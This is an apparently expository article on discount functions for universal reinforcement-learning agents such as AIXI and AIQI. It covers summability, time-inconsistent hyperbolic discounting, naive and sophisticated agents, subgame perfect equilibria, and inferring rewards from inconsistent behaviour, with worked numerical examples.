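An exponential discounter sees only a fixed distance ahead, so its value depends on whether it is at the start of a run of ones or of zeros. With weights 1/(k ln²k), the horizon grows so quickly that it eventually covers many runs, even when their lengths double. Hutter shows that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the long-run average exists. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the long-run average exists whenever the discounted value has a limit. Power weights meet both conditions, so for them each limit exists exactly when the other does.

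This works because a non-increasing list of weights can be cut into flat horizontal layers. Each layer gives equal weight to every reward from the current step k up to some later step, so it contributes an ordinary average. The discounted value is a mixture of these averages. If most layers are long compared with k, their averages are close to the long-run average. The argument works only if the weights never increase. For example, if the weights are zero at odd steps and all the rewards come at odd steps, the discounted value is zero while the average is 0.5. The theorem therefore does not cover the universal discount, whose weights rise and fall.

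Agents with the two goals may still behave differently, because the theorem compares two measures of one sequence of rewards, and the agents may choose different sequences. In the waiting example, both measures give 0.5 for the agent with power weights, which gets 0.5 a step for ever, and zero for the agent that maximises its average, which gets nothing.

### Leaving discounting to the environment

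Legg and Hutter propose using no discount function and letting the environment make late rewards smaller. The discount matrix can represent this too. Every entry is 1, so all the lists are identical and the agent is time consistent. If an environment gives 0.8^t times the original reward at step t, the undiscounted agent behaves exactly as an exponential discounter would in the original environment. The environment can also make how much the agent loses by waiting depend on what it has done so far, which no fixed list of weights can do.

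But the undiscounted agent still needs the restriction on environments that makes hyperbolic weights unsuitable for a universal agent.

### Where results about AIXI use the finite sum

Most formal work on AIXI includes summability in the definition of a discount function. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines one as a list of non-negative weights tied to dates, with a finite total. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with such a discount function, every environment has a best policy if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. AIXI depends on this result because it is defined as a best policy for a weighted mixture of environments.

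Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the same guarantee to study how hard AIXI's choices are to compute. They show that even a program that may keep revising its answer cannot in general settle on AIXI's exact action, but it can settle on the actions of an agent whose value is within any chosen margin of the best. Here too the agent has an endless future, but because the weights have a finite sum, rewards beyond some late step can change its value only slightly. Leike and Hutter require only that a program can approximate each weight from below, so their results allow the universal discount, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* excludes by requiring computable weights.

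Results about learning need the finite sum for another reason. They concern whether the gap between an agent's value and the best possible value closes as the agent grows older. When the weights are summable, the total remaining weight shrinks towards zero, so the unnormalised gap would close for every agent, even one that learned nothing. Lattimore and Hutter therefore divide each value by the remaining weight, which requires that weight to be finite and above zero.

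A finite sum of rewards is not always enough for an agent to learn to act near-optimally. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that, unlike AIXI, does not build a model of its environment. It learns to predict the discounted reward it will receive over the next H steps after each possible action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible value if its class of predictors includes the correct one. The random actions matter because, as they note, no deterministic policy can do this in every computable environment when the margin is below 1/4.

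Kim and Lee's main proof uses exponential weights. They extend it to other weights tied to dates if the ratio of each weight to the previous one eventually stays below some number less than 1. These weights fall at least as fast as some exponential, so the effective horizon stays below a fixed limit and a single H works at every age.

Power weights fail this condition. For 1/(k(k+1)), the ratio of successive weights is k/(k+2), which approaches 1. At age k, the next H steps contain H/(k+H) of the remaining weight, so an agent that predicts 1,000 steps ahead covers half of it at age 1,000 but only 0.1% at age 1 million. Making AIQI's H grow with age may not solve the problem, because Lattimore and Hutter's two-button example suggests that, with these weights, no agent could have such a guarantee in every computable environment if the margin were small.

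## What an agent with inconsistent discounting does

When every policy has a finite value, an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights can have a best plan at every step and still abandon it at the next. Its behavior depends on whether it anticipates these changes of plan.

A *naive* agent finds the best plan under its current discount weights, takes the first action, and plans again at the next step. An agent that foresees its changes of mind can instead treat its later selves as other players in a game. Economists make the same distinction for beta-delta consumers, and Lattimore and Hutter extend it to any discount matrix, provided the remaining future value goes to zero in the way their existence theorem requires.

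### Replanning at every step

In one example, an agent chooses at each step whether to take a reward or move on and get nothing for that step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. Once the agent takes a reward, it gets nothing more.

Suppose the agent has a moving window of two steps, so it counts this step and the next equally and ignores everything later. At step 1 it moves on, intending to take the 2/3. At step 2 its window includes the 3/4, so it moves on again. It always intends to take the reward at the next step, so it ends up with nothing. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 plans at step 1 to take the 2/3 at step 2, and does so.

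The next table shows how a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.1 values the rewards at each step.

| Time of decision | 1/2 at step 1 | 2/3 at step 2 | 3/4 at step 3 | 4/5 at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.625 | 0.615 |
| Step 2 | past | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.667 |
| Step 3 | past | past | 0.750 | 0.727 |

This agent plans from the start to take the 3/4 at step 3, and it keeps to the plan although its weights are inconsistent. With κ = 0.13, it would switch. At step 1 it would value the 3/4 at 0.595 and the 2/3 at 0.590, but at step 2 it would take the 2/3, because the 3/4 would then be worth 0.664, slightly less than 2/3. Switching would reduce the value by less than 1% under its original weights.

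A hyperbolic discounter never waits forever here. It keeps waiting at step k only if κ is less than 1/(k(k+2)), and for any κ, this condition eventually fails as k increases. Its impatience grows as a reward comes near, so the worst it can do is take a reward too early.

When the agent faces a cost, the same impatience leads to delay. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) describes a smoker with κ = 1 per year who can pay a cost to quit or pay a final cost at death. If quitting today costs 1, quitting in s years costs e^(s/2), which he values today at e^(s/2)/(1+s). This value is lowest at s = 1, at about 0.82. He therefore keeps planning to quit in a year, until he has less than a year to live and prefers to leave the cost to the end.

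Moving windows are common in programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because most games do not have rewards arranged like those in their example.

### How much replanning can cost

Lattimore and Hutter also give a limit on the harm when an agent's weights are nearly consistent. They measure the loss by the agent's weights at step 1, as the value of its original best plan minus the value of what it actually does. Let Δ(k,k+1) be the total difference between the lists of weights for steps k and k+1, added up over all dates from k+1 onwards. Then

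loss ≤ Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + ... + Δ(t−1,t) + ε,

where t is a step late enough that no policy has more than ε of value still to come. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one list with the next can change the gap between two plans by at most Δ.

Rounding errors, for example, cause only a small loss. Suppose an agent uses exponential weights with δ = 0.95, tied to dates, and recalculates each weight at every step with an error of up to one part in a million. It then loses at most about 0.0008 in total, while a plan can be worth up to 20. The bound on moving windows in the earlier section comes from the same theorem.

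The theorem's bound is not useful for the sliding hyperbola. From step k to step k+1, the weight of a reward t steps after step k rises from 1/(1+κt) to 1/(1+κ(t−1)). These increases sum to 1 over all later dates, because everything cancels except the first weight, which is 1. The bound therefore grows by 1 at every step, whatever κ is, and soon exceeds the most the agent could lose. This happens even for the agent with κ = 0.1 in the table, which loses nothing.

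But in the worst case, the loss can nearly reach the bound. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the reward at the current step and counts all later rewards equally up to a last date. At each step, the agent can either start collecting almost 1 per step or move on, which lets it collect at a slightly higher rate later. Because it ignores the current step, it sees no loss in moving on, so it keeps doing so until the last date has passed. In a twelve-step version, it can lose 9.9 when the bound is 10.02.

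### A simulated procrastinator

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated a naive agent of this kind. AIμ is a version of AIXI that already knows its environment, so learning did not affect the agent's choices. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or advance along a path that gave a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step and nothing before. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, following the path would yield a total reward of 33,000, compared with 792 for always taking the 4.

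The agent used the standard hyperbola, with an exponent of 1, and searched ten steps ahead, a cut-off that made its values finite. Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3 and compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier. At κ = 1.8, the agent always planned to take one more 4 and then follow the path, so it took the 4 at all 200 steps.

They report that the agent was short-sighted for κ below 1.8 and far-sighted above it, although a larger κ should make an agent less patient. In a two-page conference abstract on the same experiment, Lamont and colleagues report far-sighted behaviour below 1.8 and short-sighted behaviour above it.

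Neither version matches the stated formula. The delay before the 1,000 is five steps if the agent sets out now and six if it takes a 4 first.

| κ | Set out now | Take one 4, then set out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 147 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 89 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 20.4 |

By this calculation, the agent should follow the path at every κ in the experiment. It would prefer to take a 4 first only if κ were above about 8. At κ = 10, it would procrastinate as Lamont and colleagues describe, because it would always prefer to take one more 4 before setting out.

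Their test of weights tied to dates has a similar problem. They gave step k the weight k^(−1.01) and report that the agent took the 4 for about 100 steps, then followed the path some of the time, and finally all of the time. A growing horizon would produce changes in that order. But by the formula, setting out at the first step is worth 164 and taking a 4 first is worth 144, so the agent should never have been short-sighted. The simulation clearly illustrates procrastination, but its parameter values don't reliably indicate when procrastination will occur.

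### Treating later selves as players

An agent that expects to change its mind can avoid some of these losses. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and finish, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and then 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

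| Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value of the remaining rewards at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | none left |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent turns down the 4 because it hopes to get 1, 1 and 3. At step 2 it takes the 3 instead, so it ends up with a plan it valued at only 5. An agent that works backwards from the end foresees this and takes the 4.

For an endless future, Lattimore and Hutter look for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. This is a policy that, after any history, no single self would want to depart from if all the other selves followed it.

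The agent with the two-step window has exactly two such policies in the environment with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The current self prefers to wait if the next self will take its reward. If the next self will wait, the current self should take its own reward, because any later one is outside its window. Selves that take the reward must therefore alternate with selves that wait. In one equilibrium, the selves at odd steps take it, so the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the selves at even steps take it, so the agent gets 2/3 at step 2.

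Both equilibria are better than getting nothing, as the naive agent does. The first self prefers the second equilibrium and can move on in the hope of reaching it, but the definition does not guarantee that the next self will act. Lattimore and Hutter regard the choice between equilibria as an open question and another reason to use time-consistent weights.

The proof that an equilibrium always exists starts with a simpler environment in which all rewards after some step n are zero. The agent can find an equilibrium policy there by working backwards from step n. Letting n grow gives an infinite sequence of these policies, and some subsequence converges to a policy, as in the proof that a best policy exists.

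This limiting policy is an equilibrium in the original environment. Suppose instead that some self could gain a fixed amount by departing from it. For a large enough n, the policy from the shortened environment agrees with the limit for so long that the two have almost the same value. The rewards after step n are also worth almost nothing. The same self could then gain by departing in the shortened environment too, which contradicts how that environment's policy was chosen.

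The proof depends on late rewards having little value. Without discounting, the same environment of rising rewards has no equilibrium. If only finitely many selves act under a policy, there is a point after which none do, and any self past that point would do better to act at once. If infinitely many selves act, each of them would do better to wait and let a later self take a larger reward.

An equilibrium policy can also behave in ways that no fixed list of weights would produce. In the earlier choice between taking 4 and getting 1, 1 and 3, the agent takes the 4 because its next self would take an immediate 3 instead of continuing. If that immediate reward were only 1, the next self would continue, so the agent would turn down the 4. Lattimore and Hutter put both versions in one environment and let chance decide which one the agent enters. An agent that maximised a single weighted sum would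 rank 4 against 1, 1 and 3 the same way in both versions, because the rewards and dates are identical. The equilibrium agent ranks them differently because the immediate reward available to its next self differs, even though it never takes that reward in either version.

To have this kind of foresight, an agent must know the weights it will use at every later step and be able to work out how its later selves will act on them.

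### How an agent might reach an equilibrium

Huang and Nguyen-Huu suggest that an agent start from its usual policy and improve it by asking what it should do now if all its later selves follow that policy. The agent repeats this until the policy stops changing. The smoker needs only one round. If his later selves will never quit, smoking until his death in s years is worse than quitting today when e^(s/2) is more than 1+s, which happens for s above about 2.5. With ten years left, it is about 13.5 times as bad as quitting today, even after discounting. The smoker therefore quits at once, unless he has less than about 2.5 years to live.

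Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that in their continuous-time stopping problems this procedure leads from the naive policy to an equilibrium if

D(s)·D(t) ≤ D(s+t) for all delays s and t.

Hyperbolic and beta-delta weights both meet this condition. A two-step moving window does not, because D(1)·D(1) is 1 and D(2) is 0. In the environment of rising rewards, the same reasoning would never reach a stable plan, because each self should act if all later selves wait, but should wait if they all act.

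The equilibrium that the procedure selects depends on where the agent starts, and there may be others. Huang and Nguyen-Huu also consider a company whose value changes at random but cannot fall below zero. The owner wants to sell, and discounts the price hyperbolically with κ = 1. At the start, the best plan is to sell when the value reaches √(1+s), where s is the time elapsed, so the owner plans to demand a higher price as time passes. A naive owner makes a new plan at every moment, which resets s to 0, and therefore sells as soon as the value reaches 1.

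In this problem, selling at any fixed threshold from 0 to about 0.946 is an equilibrium. A threshold of 0 means selling at once, whatever the price. This is an equilibrium because if the owner's later self will sell an instant from now, she gains nothing by waiting. An owner who starts from the naive threshold of 1 reaches 0.922 after one round of reasoning. This explains how she might arrive at that equilibrium, but not why she should prefer it to the others.

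Economists face the same difficulty with beta-delta weights. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found a continuum of equilibria when they put these weights into a standard model of economic growth. A common way to narrow the set of equilibria is to assume that a person uses the same rule in every period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes this assumption and requires the rule to be the person's best response to her own future use of it.

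Computing an equilibrium is harder with hyperbolic weights than with beta-delta weights, because the calculation cannot be done period by period. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) tests several learning methods on an investor who divides wealth between spending and investment and uses the weights 1/(1+κt). It compares the results with the equilibrium policy, which is obtained from equations that account for the investor's changing preferences. A method that optimises along simulated paths matched this policy almost exactly. A standard learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each situation from the value of the next, did worst.

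Another approach, *entropy regularisation*, gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Each self's behaviour then changes gradually as its expectations of later selves change, instead of jumping from one action to another. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies whether equilibria exist in this setting and how to find them by repeatedly improving a policy.

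### Inferring goals from inconsistent behaviour

To infer an inconsistent agent's goals from its behavior, an observer must first decide what kind of agent it is. Skalse and Abate define three types and illustrate them with an agent deciding whether to join a gym and exercise. The agent gets a reward of −1 for joining, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 one step later from the benefit of exercise. With κ = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

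| Type | Behaviour | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Joins, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without joining | 0 |

A *resolute* agent keeps using the discount weights it had at the start, and a *sophisticated* agent follows an equilibrium policy. With exponential discounting, all three types behave the same way.

Skalse and Abate prove that all three types of policy exist in tasks that must end by a fixed step, where hyperbolic values are always finite. A resolute agent may need to know how much time has passed since the start. For example, it may prefer a reward of 2 now to a reward of 3 one step later if the choice comes at the start, but prefer the 3 if the same choice comes two steps into the task. The other two types of agent can choose based on the current situation alone.

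Some tasks have no fixed time limit but are certain to end eventually. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent with κ = 1 keeps returning to a fork. One branch gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the fork two steps later, with a 1% chance that the task ends on the way. The other gives a reward of 100 after 29 steps and ends the task. If the agent will take the 1 on every future visit, taking it now as well is worth 3.01 in total, while the 100 is worth 3.33, so it should take the 100 now. But if it will take the 100 on its next visit, taking the 1 first is worth about 4.09 in total, so it should take the 1 now.

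Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy in this example must be partly random, but this holds only for policies that depend only on the current situation. An agent with memory can count its visits, taking the 100 on every 34th visit and the 1 on all the others. When it is due to take the 100, waiting for the next such visit would be worth slightly less than 3.33, and on every other visit taking the 1 is worth more than that. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also implies that an equilibrium without randomness exists here.

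To study what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards, Skalse and Abate assume that the agent usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes, with the probability of each action depending on how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. The observer knows the environment, the type of agent and its discount function, and has unlimited observations. Still, many different sets of rewards fit the behaviour equally well, because adding the same amount to the value of every action in a situation leaves the probabilities unchanged.

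This becomes a problem when the observer wants to predict choices under a different discount function. Suppose an agent with κ = 1 chooses between a reward now and a reward in nine steps, which it weights by 0.1.

| Possible rewards | Hyperbolic values (κ = 1) | Exponential values (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 now or 12 later | 5 and 1.2 | 5 and 4.6 |
| 6 now or 22 later | 6 and 2.2 | 6 and 8.5 |

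The hyperbolic values differ by 3.8 in both rows, so the agent behaves identically and the observer cannot tell which rewards are correct. But an exponential discounter would take the immediate reward in the first row and wait in the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that such an environment exists whenever two discount functions differ at a delay that could occur in the task. If the functions differ in the weight they give to the next step, the problem arises in nearly every environment that must end by a fixed step. It also affects an observer who wants to predict one exponential discounter's choices from those of another with a different δ. It matters especially for inconsistent agents, because a helper who wants to support someone's long-run plans may have to weight her rewards differently than she does when she chooses.

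These results are about what an observer can learn from a single environment. If the observer could also offer the same two rewards with a delay of only four steps, the later reward would have a weight of 0.2. The gap between the hyperbolic values would be 2.6 for the first pair and 1.6 for the second, so the observer could tell from the agent's choices which rewards were correct.
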